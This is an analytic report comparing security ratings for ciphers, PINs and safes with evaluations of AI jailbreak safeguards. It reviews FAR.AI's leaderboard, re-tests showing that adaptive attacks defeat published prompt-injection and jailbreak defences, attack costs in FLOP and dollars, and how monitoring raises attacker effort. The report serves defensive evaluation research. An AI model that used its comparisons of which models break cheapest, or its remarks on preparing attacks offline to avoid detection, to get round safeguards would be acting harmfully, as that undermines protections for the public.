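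In July, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models under identical conditions. All the attacks were built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, with 1,000 selected at random and the other 500 guided by experts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the difference in attack cost at more than a hundredfold.

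Expert guidance made attacks much more effective. The 500 guided attacks on Grok produced 385 jailbreaks, while the 1,000 random ones produced 63. For the two models that resisted all 1,500 attacks, the results suggest that fewer than about one in 500 attacks of this kind would succeed. They are poor evidence about other kinds of attack, and FAR.AI itself describes its standard as a floor.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that in a June test, 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, which tests AI models for such weaknesses, worked on Fable 5 the day it came out. This doesn't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's results, because 0DIN did not require its jailbreaks to be universal, and Anthropic had added a classifier by the time FAR.AI published.

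*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tried five families of attack on seven smaller models and found that the models' ranking also depended on how it measured success. It concludes that nobody should rank models without first validating the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded.

### Re-tests of published defences

Many defences look strong until somebody other than their designers attacks them. Nine of the defences for image classifiers presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 had no mathematical certificate and were meant to withstand attackers with full access to the classifier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the nine completely, reducing accuracy under attack to about zero, and broke another partly. All seven hid the information that standard attacks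 relied on without removing the classifier's weak points.

Athalye and colleagues quote Schneier's remark that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself can't break. They also report that they could not break one of the nine defences they examined at all. That defence trains classifiers on attacks. Its designers had stated exactly how much an attacker could alter an image, which let others keep trying to break it under the same rules.

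Most defences for language models have also done badly in re-tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
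|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

For one of the defences trained on known attacks, the reported success rate of a standard set of test attacks was 2%. An adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared people with an automated attack, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time.

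The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. The results therefore give the attacks' success rate (e) but not the effort required (T), so they cannot be turned into security levels, which depend on T/e. They do show that a low attack success rate reported by a defence's own designers deserves little trust. Anthropic's trials are much better evidence than most of the designers' original evaluations, because outsiders knew how the system worked and earned money for beating it.

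### Why scrutiny accumulates for a cipher

NIST chose AES through an open competition. It invited designs in 1997, announced fifteen candidates in 1998, narrowed them to five in 1999, and chose the winner in 2000. All the designs were public, and rival teams had good reason to attack one another's work. AES has not changed since it became a standard, so an attack that failed in 2005 is still evidence about the cipher people use today.

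Cryptanalysts can also make partial progress that others can build on. They publish attacks on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. If the best attack reaches seven of ten rounds, everyone can see how many are left. Researchers can test an AI safeguard with parts removed, as Sharma and colleagues did with a sample of attacks from their bounty. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with a classifier on requests, and 0.5% with a second classifier on answers. These results show which part helps most, but not how close anyone is to breaking the whole system.

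Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacking language models may not be making meaningful progress. Many of the most important models are closed, and companies update them without announcing it, so researchers often can't tell which version they tested. That version may no longer exist when somebody tries to repeat the result.

The lack of a clear definition of harm adds to the difficulty. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge, and many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it is harmless. Rando and colleagues point out that when a defence filters a model's output and the filter resembles the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, giving the defence a nearly perfect score.

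Much of the best evidence about AI safeguards is also confidential. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that until December 2025 the Institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report itself does not name the two systems in its ten-minute and seven-hour comparison. This secrecy is reasonable because other people could immediately use a working jailbreak against a live service, whereas an attack on a shortened version of AES doesn't help anyone read encrypted messages. But it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the seven-hour attack, building on it, or checking whether the company fixed the weakness.

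Far fewer people can red-team AI safeguards in depth than can do cryptanalysis. The Institute, one of the largest bodies of its kind, has only about 100 employees for all its research. A person who studies a commercial chatbot usually needs an account, cannot inspect the classifiers, and may lose access for attempting attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that people still find the best attacks on both computer systems and language models. When few skilled attackers are available, a failed search is therefore weaker evidence that a safeguard is secure.

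Knowledge of attacks accumulates. Testers can run FAR.AI's catalogue of techniques and 0DIN's stock of known jailbreaks against any new model, which is a sensible minimum test. They still need to devise new attacks, because Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that had already done well against collections of known attacks.

### The value of secrecy and monitoring

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key, a rule that dates from the nineteenth century. Nasr and colleagues want evaluators of AI safeguards to make the same assumption. In one of their experiments, an automated attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. If each attempt takes the same effort, keeping MELON's design secret increases the attacker's work by only about a quarter,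 which is about a third of a bit of security.

Monitoring is probably worth much more. Someone searching for an AES key can work unseen on their own computers, but someone attacking a hosted chatbot has to send every attempt to the company that defends it. The red teams in Cunningham and colleagues' study made between 53,000 and 114,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability. If an account kept triggering the company's classifiers, the company could close it long before it reached that many queries. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, but this takes extra effort that none of the trials measured.

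Anthropic argues that its public challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as it found them. Both points are fair, and they suggest that a real attack would take more effort than the trial did, though nobody has measured how much more.

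An AI developer can repair a safeguard in under three weeks, which is faster than anyone could replace a widely used cipher. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier. The security company F5 reports Anthropic's claim that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests.

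However, each repair changes the tested system. A fix for one technique usually strengthens the safeguard, but it may open a new gap, and earlier failed attacks are then only indirect evidence about the new version. Rando and colleagues accept that complex, partly secret defences protect users in practice, but warn that such defences make rigorous and repeatable testing impossible. None of these advantages applies to models with published weights, because an attacker can run them privately, remove their safeguards, and ignore later fixes.

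### How much the gains are worth

The measured improvements are substantial. Besides the fortyfold increase in the time the Institute needed for an attack, Anthropic reports that its classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Hall counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, but he calls the last figure a minimum because the government's restrictions cut the testing short.

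Rando and colleagues reply that newer models may resist typical attacks better while the worst case has hardly improved. This is a good objection to success rates on fixed lists of attacks, but it is less convincing against the Institute's times, which measure how long determined experts need to find an attack that works. By that measure, the best-defended systems have improved a great deal, though only from ten minutes to several hours. Davies thinks the field is still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

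An AI safeguard may not need decades of scrutiny to be useful. The Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities and give governments and others time to prepare. A cipher has to remain secure for as long as the message matters, because an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and read it in twenty years if the cipher breaks. A blocked request gives an attacker nothing to store, so a hosted safeguard can be effective if the company replaces it before attackers find a way through. If they get through first, the company can fix the safeguard but cannot take back the answers the model has already given them.

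## Attack cost in computation and dollars

The time a red team needs to break a safeguard depends heavily on who is on the team. Two studies from the summer of 2026 use units that vary less between attackers. One counts the arithmetic operations a computer performs during an attack, and the other estimates what an attacker would pay the company hosting the model. These studies are probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a work factor for AI safeguards.

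### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that an attack success rate does not measure the effort an attack takes. If one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another refuses nine times before complying, a test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%.

One measure of an attack's effort is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. These are the additions and multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. A model with N parameters, the numbers it learns in training, performs about 2NL operations to process L tokens. An answer of 250 tokens from a model with eight billion parameters therefore takes about 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 250 = 4 × 10^12 operations, or 4 teraFLOP. An attack's total also includes the operations of any other model the attacker uses and of a model that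 judges whether each answer is harmful. Unlike running time, this total stays the same if the attacker buys a faster processor.

Ehghaghi and colleagues draw a risk-compute curve by allowing the attacker one query per request, then two, and so on up to ten. For each limit, they plot the risk, defined as the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, against the average computation spent per request. The attacker stops working on a request after succeeding.

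Suppose an attacker has ten requests and each query takes 10 teraFLOP. Three requests succeed on the first query and three more on the second. With one query allowed per request, the average computation is 10 teraFLOP per request and the risk is 30%. With two allowed, three requests take 10 teraFLOP each and seven take 20, so the average is 17 teraFLOP and the risk is 60%.

The cost to reach 50% risk, written C@0.5, is the average cost at the smallest allowance that brings the risk to at least 50%. In this example it is 17 teraFLOP. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten queries, the paper records the cost as infinite, although the result shows only that ten queries weren't enough.

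### Ten small models and three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models that anyone can download, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and repeated every test with ten random seeds.

The three attacks require very different amounts of computation. A template attack uses stock wording, so it needs computation only for the model's answers and the judge. A rewriting attack also needs a second language model to revise the request. A white-box attack needs a copy of the target model's weights, and each step takes about as much computation as 131 passes through the model. The table gives the computation needed to reach 50% risk, in teraFLOP, for eight of the models.

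| Model | White-box attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferred answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning (finished) | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
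| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, same size, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Breaking the finished Tulu 3, which has eight billion parameters, took 503.6, 72.4 or 25.7 teraFLOP, depending on the attack. The white-box attack took the most, so an evaluator who tried only that one would have overestimated the work an attacker needs by a factor of about 20.

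Later training sometimes lowered the cost of attacks. Training on example answers made Tulu 3 much harder to break, but the next two stages halved the cost of the template attack and raised the share of requests on which it succeeded within ten queries from 50% to 90%. Tulu 3's developers had also reported that safety declined in the later stages. A cost measured partway through training may therefore be badly wrong for the released model.

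Extra safety training had mixed results too. It raised the cost of breaking Qwen3 by 43% for the rewriting attack and 16% for the template attack. But the white-box attack reached 50% on the safety-trained version, which it hadn't done on the ordinary one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the developers had trained the model only on natural-language attacks, which look very different from this one. Costs also varied by type of harm. With the template attack on the safety-trained model, requests about harassment cost about five times as much as requests about computer intrusion.

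Larger models take more computation to break, but part of the increase is unrelated to safety. The white-box attack took 20 times as much computation on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so the same number of attack steps would take about 14 times as much computation. It was still somewhat harder to break, since the attack's success rate within ten queries fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one. With templates, the rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

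Including the judge's computation also inflates the lower figures. The judge has eight billion parameters and processes each request along with its answer. Under the formula, the judge accounts for well over 90% of the computation in a template attack on the smallest model, but a real attacker could read the answer instead of using a judge.

The paper's figures for judging are also inconsistent. The judge's input averages at least 1,800 tokens, according to the paper, so a single judgement should take about 29 teraFLOP, more than the 25.7 teraFLOP reported for the entire template attack on the finished Tulu 3. Either the stated length is wrong or the attacks with the lowest reported totals took more computation than the table shows.

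The comparisons between models look more reliable than the absolute figures. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the tests with 100 requests from JailbreakBench, and the models came out in almost the same order. Attacking the finished Tulu 3 took 494.1, 83.4 and 27.3 teraFLOP. However, some of the JailbreakBench requests also appear in HarmBench, so the second test is not fully independent.

### From teraFLOP to bits

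The highest and lowest costs for the finished Tulu 3 convert to bits as follows:

log2(503.6 × 10^12) ≈ 48.8

log2(25.7 × 10^12) ≈ 44.5

About half of the requests succeed at these costs, so by the T/e rule each success takes up to twice as much work, or one more bit.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 128 bits of AES because the units differ. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion floating-point operations a second would need about five seconds for 503.6 teraFLOP. The RSA estimates are in processor cycles, and a core running at two billion cycles a second would take almost three days to complete 503.6 trillion cycles.

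In practice, the graphics processors ran well below full speed. The white-box attack took three to ten hours for 200 requests on one processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request. If a processor rents for a dollar an hour, even the slowest attack costs at most about five cents per request.

A security level also depends on the known attack that needs the least computation, so the relevant figure for Tulu 3 is 44.5 bits, not 48.8. That figure is only an upper bound, based on three attacks that were not designed for the particular model. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that adaptive attacks would probably give tighter bounds.

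An attacker may also be able to do the computationally intensive part of the work on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared white-box attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The attacks succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and further computation hardly helped. These rates are low, but someone targeting a commercial model could prepare the attacks on their own computer, where the company can't detect it.

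Finally, no parameter predicts how much computation it will take to break the next model. All four versions of Tulu 3 have the same number of parameters, yet the template attack took between 9.2 and 52.4 teraFLOP, and the amount both rose and fell as training continued. Davies found that capability scores also predict it poorly. An evaluator therefore has to attack each new model to measure it.

The absolute figures are even less informative about commercial systems. Davies reports that models with published weights are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small models with published weights. Their method is more useful for comparing versions of one model under the same attacks, as long as nobody treats the result as the cost of the best attack.

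### FAR.AI's dollar estimates

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the cost in dollars of attacking four commercial models. For each model, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, divided their spending on randomly assembled attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

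To count as universal in a domain, an attack had to pass three rounds of testing. It had to work on at least four of eight requests, then at least half of 24 others, and finally at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain. An answer counted as a success only if it passed automatic checks for compliance, relevance and harmful detail.

Timm and colleagues compared these checks with human judgements of 600 answers. The checks wrongly passed 2.3% of the answers that people judged unsuccessful and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The 75% threshold is therefore stricter than it looks, because an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76% if the checks were equally likely to miss any successful answer.

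The checks missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology, so a perfect attack there would score about 67% and fail. The lack of universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems. However, the same checks found ten such jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. xAI and Google also blocked at least 80% of plain biological requests before the model could answer, so their safeguards are probably stronger in biology.

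FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates what the $58 buys. It claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. According to the technical report, a jailbreak counts if it works in at least one domain. The randomly assembled jailbreaks tended to work in only one, and none of these was universal in biology.

### The cost model in Appendix B

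Dividing spending by the number of jailbreaks has a drawback, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak and 63 successes may be minor variations on a few ideas. In Appendix B, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the average amount an attacker would spend before finding the first jailbreak.

The attacker takes candidate attacks in random order and tries each on eight requests. If it works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on more requests, up to 103 in total. The attacker stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75% of the larger set. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

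cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V/W) × D.

Here c is the average price of an attempt, and s is the share of candidates that pass the eight-request screening. V is the number of candidates in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker goes through about V/W candidates. D, which corrects for near-duplicates, equals 1 if the successful attacks share no distinguishing techniques and rises as they share more.

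The figure of 103 requests comes from a standard sample-size formula. That many are needed to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one.

As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs two cents, D is 1.5, and of 1,000 candidates, 5% pass the screening and 20 pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per candidate and tries 50 candidates, which costs 0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5, or about $19. Skipping the screening and testing every candidate 103 times would cost about $155.

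The table gives Timm and colleagues' estimates for the domains where they found universal jailbreaks.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

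The announcement gives a jailbreak cost of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, calculated by simple division. Other methods give $206 and $954 for the same model and domain, so the estimates span more than five bits.

Timm and colleagues also rate protection by the cost of an attack, as weak below $500 and strong above $5,000. Gemini's cyber protection is moderate against an attacker who screens candidates and strong against one who doesn't. A sensible attacker would screen them, so the moderate rating is the one to use.

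Depending on the settings used, the median cost across domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two models cost far more.

If a company halved its price per token, the formula's estimate of the cost of an attack would also halve, a loss of one bit, even though the safeguards hadn't changed. The formula also leaves out the cost of the attacker's time, of building the tools, and of replacing accounts that the company closes. Timm and colleagues accept that for attackers without FAR.AI's tools, the estimates show only how models compare, not the absolute price of an attack.

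### What 1,000 failed attacks can rule out

If no candidate succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues avoid this by setting W to about 3, following the rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut. If a share p of all candidates would work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 1,000 failures rule out any higher rate at 95% confidence. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need to try at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works.

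Some attackers would succeed sooner than average. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, about one attacker in four would find a jailbreak within their first 100 tries. The report's statement that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200 is therefore too strong, even if the average is right.

The bound also applies only to FAR.AI's pool, which contains more than 10^8 possible combinations of techniques. With 1,000 failed tests, we can't rule out that 0.3% of these combinations work, which would mean more than 300,000 successful jailbreaks.

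More testing would lower the bound on the success rate only slowly. It would take about three million random tests without a success to show that fewer than one candidate in a million works, and about 10^39 such tests to show that the rate is below 2^-128, the chance of guessing an AES-128 key in one try.

The $14,200 figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. Timm and colleagues give it for every model, although companies charge different prices, and for attackers who screen candidates as well as those who don't. An attacker who screens makes only eight attempts on each candidate that fails the screening, compared with 103 for an attacker who doesn't. If nearly all candidates fail and everything else is equal, screening should reduce the minimum cost by a factor of about 13.

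FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares the $14,200 minimum with Grok's $58, a ratio of about 245. If the minimum were 13 times lower, the ratio would be only about 19. The success rates are better evidence of a large gap. Random attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against Grok and, with 95% confidence, less than 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate against Grok was at least 21 times higher.

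### Random and expert-guided attacks

One experienced red teamer designed the 500 expert-guided attacks, using combinations of techniques that tend to work. These attacks show how much a red teamer's experience helps, but they were not a random sample, so they can't be added to the 1,000 random attacks to tighten the statistical bound.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert-guided attacks that were universal | Ratio of rates |
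|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | none |

Expert guidance reduced the number of attempts needed by about 3.6 bits for Grok and 4.7 for Gemini. If each candidate costs the same to test, an expert would spend about $5 per jailbreak on Grok and $11 on Gemini, not counting their time. The headline figures of $58 and $278 therefore overstate the cost for a skilled attacker who already has the tools, and probably understate it for a beginner who has to build them. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any particular model, and doing so might reduce the number of attempts further.

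The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Random testing is therefore a reasonable way to find where a safeguard is weak, but it can greatly underestimate how easily a skilled attacker could break it.

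### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI also used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date protections against a list of common jailbreak techniques. No known or easily discovered attack using these techniques should reliably elicit practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Other companies already use all the defences a developer would need to meet the standard.

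Failing the standard is strong evidence that a safeguard is inadequate, because its developer could have prevented the failure with published methods. Passing is much weaker evidence that a safeguard is secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This seems a sensible way to exclude the weakest products, provided that buyers don't treat a pass as proof of security.

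The biggest omission is adaptive attacks, including those that adjust to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because searching separately for every combination of techniques and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where attacks prepared in advance stop making progress.

The test is therefore least informative about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which FAR.AI most needed a harder one. It left out the AI Security Institute's automated attack from February 2026, among other methods. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

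Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or would have helped anyone cause harm. Expert reviewers also disagreed about whether some of the requests on chemistry and explosives were clearly harmful, since the information can have legitimate uses. These problems make it harder to estimate how much harm an attacker could do for $58, but they are unlikely to explain why one model yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another yielded none.

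### Later models

Timm and colleagues promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but in November 2026 FAR.AI's announcement still gave only the July results. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models aren't always more robust. The universal biological jailbreaks that expert-guided attacks had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but random attacks found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer model.

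Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* rates the chemical and biological safeguards of more recent models by the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In reports from November 2026, the success rate for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average to get past Gemini's safeguards and 71 to get past Astra's, a difference of two bits.

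But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker also found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. This may only mean that more attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. If each failed attempt also makes the next one more likely to succeed, an attacker would need fewer attempts than these averages suggest. Either way, the percentages don't measure the effort per attempt, so they can't be converted into the cost of an attack.

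## How PINs, safes and smart cards are rated

Banks, safe makers and smart-card manufacturers rate protections without assuming that a mathematical problem is hard to solve. Banks limit how many guesses a thief gets at a PIN. Safe makers and card manufacturers give samples to skilled testers, who try to break them and record the time, skill and equipment they used. These methods suit AI safeguards better than bits of security do, but they depend on conditions that AI developers don't yet meet.

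### Limited and unlimited guessing

A cryptographic key must withstand an attacker who can guess in private for as long as they like. A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, or about 20 bits, and a computer could try them all in a second. The PIN still protects a card that accepts only a few wrong guesses. If the PIN is random and the card allows ten guesses, a thief has a 10/1,000,000 chance of guessing it, or 1 in 100,000, and would have to steal about 100,000 cards, on average, to guess one PIN. The T/e rule doesn't describe this case because it applies only when the attacker can keep trying.

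NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* reports a significant gap between the strength a password needs when a website limits guesses and the strength it needs when an attacker can guess privately. The same password may face both kinds of attack, because a thief who gets only a few tries at the login page can test guesses without limit after copying the website's file of scrambled passwords.

People also choose predictable PINs. If one customer in a hundred picked the same PIN, a thief who tried it first would succeed on 1% of cards, which is 1,000 times the success rate of ten guesses against random digits. Websites can block the most common passwords, but NIST sees little benefit in very long blocklists, because an attacker reaches the guessing limit before getting far down the list. Strict limits also inconvenience honest users. Under a 2022 NIST draft, a device would be disabled after ten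 failed attempts in a row. In its comments, SEWG asked for a waiting time instead, so that owners wouldn't lose access permanently.

Safe locks usually have no such limit. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) describes dial locks with three numbers from 0 to 99, which have a million combinations, the same as a six-digit PIN. But the lock also opens if each number is slightly off, and part of the dial is unusable for the last number, so as few as 51,200 combinations are effectively different. If owners follow a typical manufacturer's advice on choosing combinations that look random, only 22,330 may remain. Trying them all by hand is impractical, but a robot that turns the dial can do it overnight or over a weekend.

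### Attempts against a hosted model

A company that hosts a model is in a similar position to the bank, because it receives every attempt and can close accounts. Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability 0.001, half of all attempts lead to a ban, and a new account costs $20. The attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average and loses about 500 accounts, so each success costs about $10,000.

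This estimate falls quickly if the assumptions are wrong:

| Change to the example | Attempts per success | Accounts lost | Cost per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | $10,000 |
| The attacker has an approach that works 1% of the time | 100 | 50 | $1,000 |
| Only 5% of attempts lead to a ban | 1,000 | 50 | $1,000 |
| Each success yields 100 answers | 1,000 | 500 | $100 |
| All three | 100 | 5 | $1 |

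The first change can happen even if the company has measured the average success rate correctly. If one attacker in ten has an approach that works 1% of the time and the other nine never succeed, the average is still 0.1%. Attempts by the same person are not independent in this case, and the attackers who succeed pay only a tenth of the calculated cost. The last change matters most for universal jailbreaks. Together, the three changes reduce the cost by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 bits.

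A bank card can also check with certainty whether a PIN is wrong. An AI company has to judge whether a request was an attack, so any limit it sets on attempts depends on another classifier that makes mistakes. If a service with ten million requests a day wrongly banned the sender of one honest request in 10,000, it could close 1,000 honest accounts daily. The company therefore can't ban everyone who looks suspicious.

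The company can change the attacker's cost by a known factor by changing the price of an account. Certified classifiers have no such setting. Charging $40 instead of $20 doubles the cost of the attack, provided that attackers can't get accounts more cheaply elsewhere, but it also makes the service more expensive for everyone else.

An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can make attempts in private, like someone guessing a cryptographic key. If each attempt takes ten seconds on a processor that rents for a dollar an hour, 1,000 attempts cost about $3. Nearly all of the $10,000 cost in the example is therefore due to monitoring, which a developer gives up permanently by releasing the weights.

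### How testers rate safes

A safe's rating shows which tools the testers used and how long the safe resisted them. The main American standard is ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), usually called UL 687 after Underwriters Laboratories, the testing organisation behind it. A TL-15 safe resists tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30. TRTL classes add cutting torches, and TXTL-60X6, the highest class, adds explosives. The suffix X6 means testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door.

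The minutes are net working time. According to the retailer Dean Safe, the clock runs only while testers are using a tool on the safe, so it stops while they replace a broken drill bit. For a related UL standard, the testing company Intertek describes a team of two experienced operators who already know how the safe is built. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches.

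A burglar usually needs much longer than the testers. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a paper from a European security trade association, explains that laboratory testers practise regularly, study the drawings and get several tries. Blaze notes that a US government container rated at zero minutes against forced entry may still take an hour or more to open in the field.

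A TL-30 rating means that good testers failed to get into the safe within 30 minutes. A red team that spends 500 hours on an AI safeguard without breaking it produces the same kind of evidence. The safe's rating is more informative because engineers understand how steel and other barrier materials behave, so drilling through a second safe of the same design should take about as long as drilling through the first. But Blaze does not consider the rating a true lower bound on break-in time, because a new tool might be much faster. He doesn't find it very meaningful as an upper bound either, because burglars rarely work in such good conditions. He recommends using ratings mainly to compare safes.

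The tools allowed in a test matter as much as the time. ESSA cites an American standard for cash machines whose two levels both require 15 minutes of resistance. The second level allows testers more tools, and ESSA considers it at least four times as secure. Red-team hours are hard to compare for the same reason, unless the evaluator also reports the team's skill, software and access to the system.

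One safe may also need several ratings. A US rule on storing controlled drugs, *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a safe to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, entry that leaves no trace for 30 man-minutes, and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours, which is 120 times as long as for forced entry. AI models need separate ratings for different types of harm for the same reason, since the AI Security Institute found a thirtyfold difference between them.

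Some European standards test products with machines instead of people. In one test of security glass, a machine swings an axe 30 times for one class and 50 for the next. Different laboratories usually get the same result, but ESSA warns that skilled burglars react to the product in ways a machine can't. Testing an AI safeguard with a fixed list of jailbreaks is similarly repeatable, but the list can't adapt to the safeguard as a skilled attacker would.

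ESSA prefers the approach of the European safe standard EN 1143-1, which gives every tool one value for the effort of bringing and using it and another for the burglar's risk. The standard combines these values with the working time into a total in resistance units. This reflects a real burglary better than counting minutes alone, but the values are subjective, and ESSA advises rechecking them every few years.

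A safe only has to hold out until someone responds to the alarm, so customers can choose a class to suit their response time. Tan (1999), in *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories*, wanted to rate computer security in the same way, but saw that resistance times would mean little until companies got better at detecting intruders. A safecracker has to finish before staff return on Monday, while a hacker who copies files may go unnoticed indefinitely. A hosted AI model is more like a safe if its monitoring works. Seven hours of resistance is useful if the company notices the attack within an hour, but much less useful if the company takes a month to notice.

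### Points for attacks on smart cards

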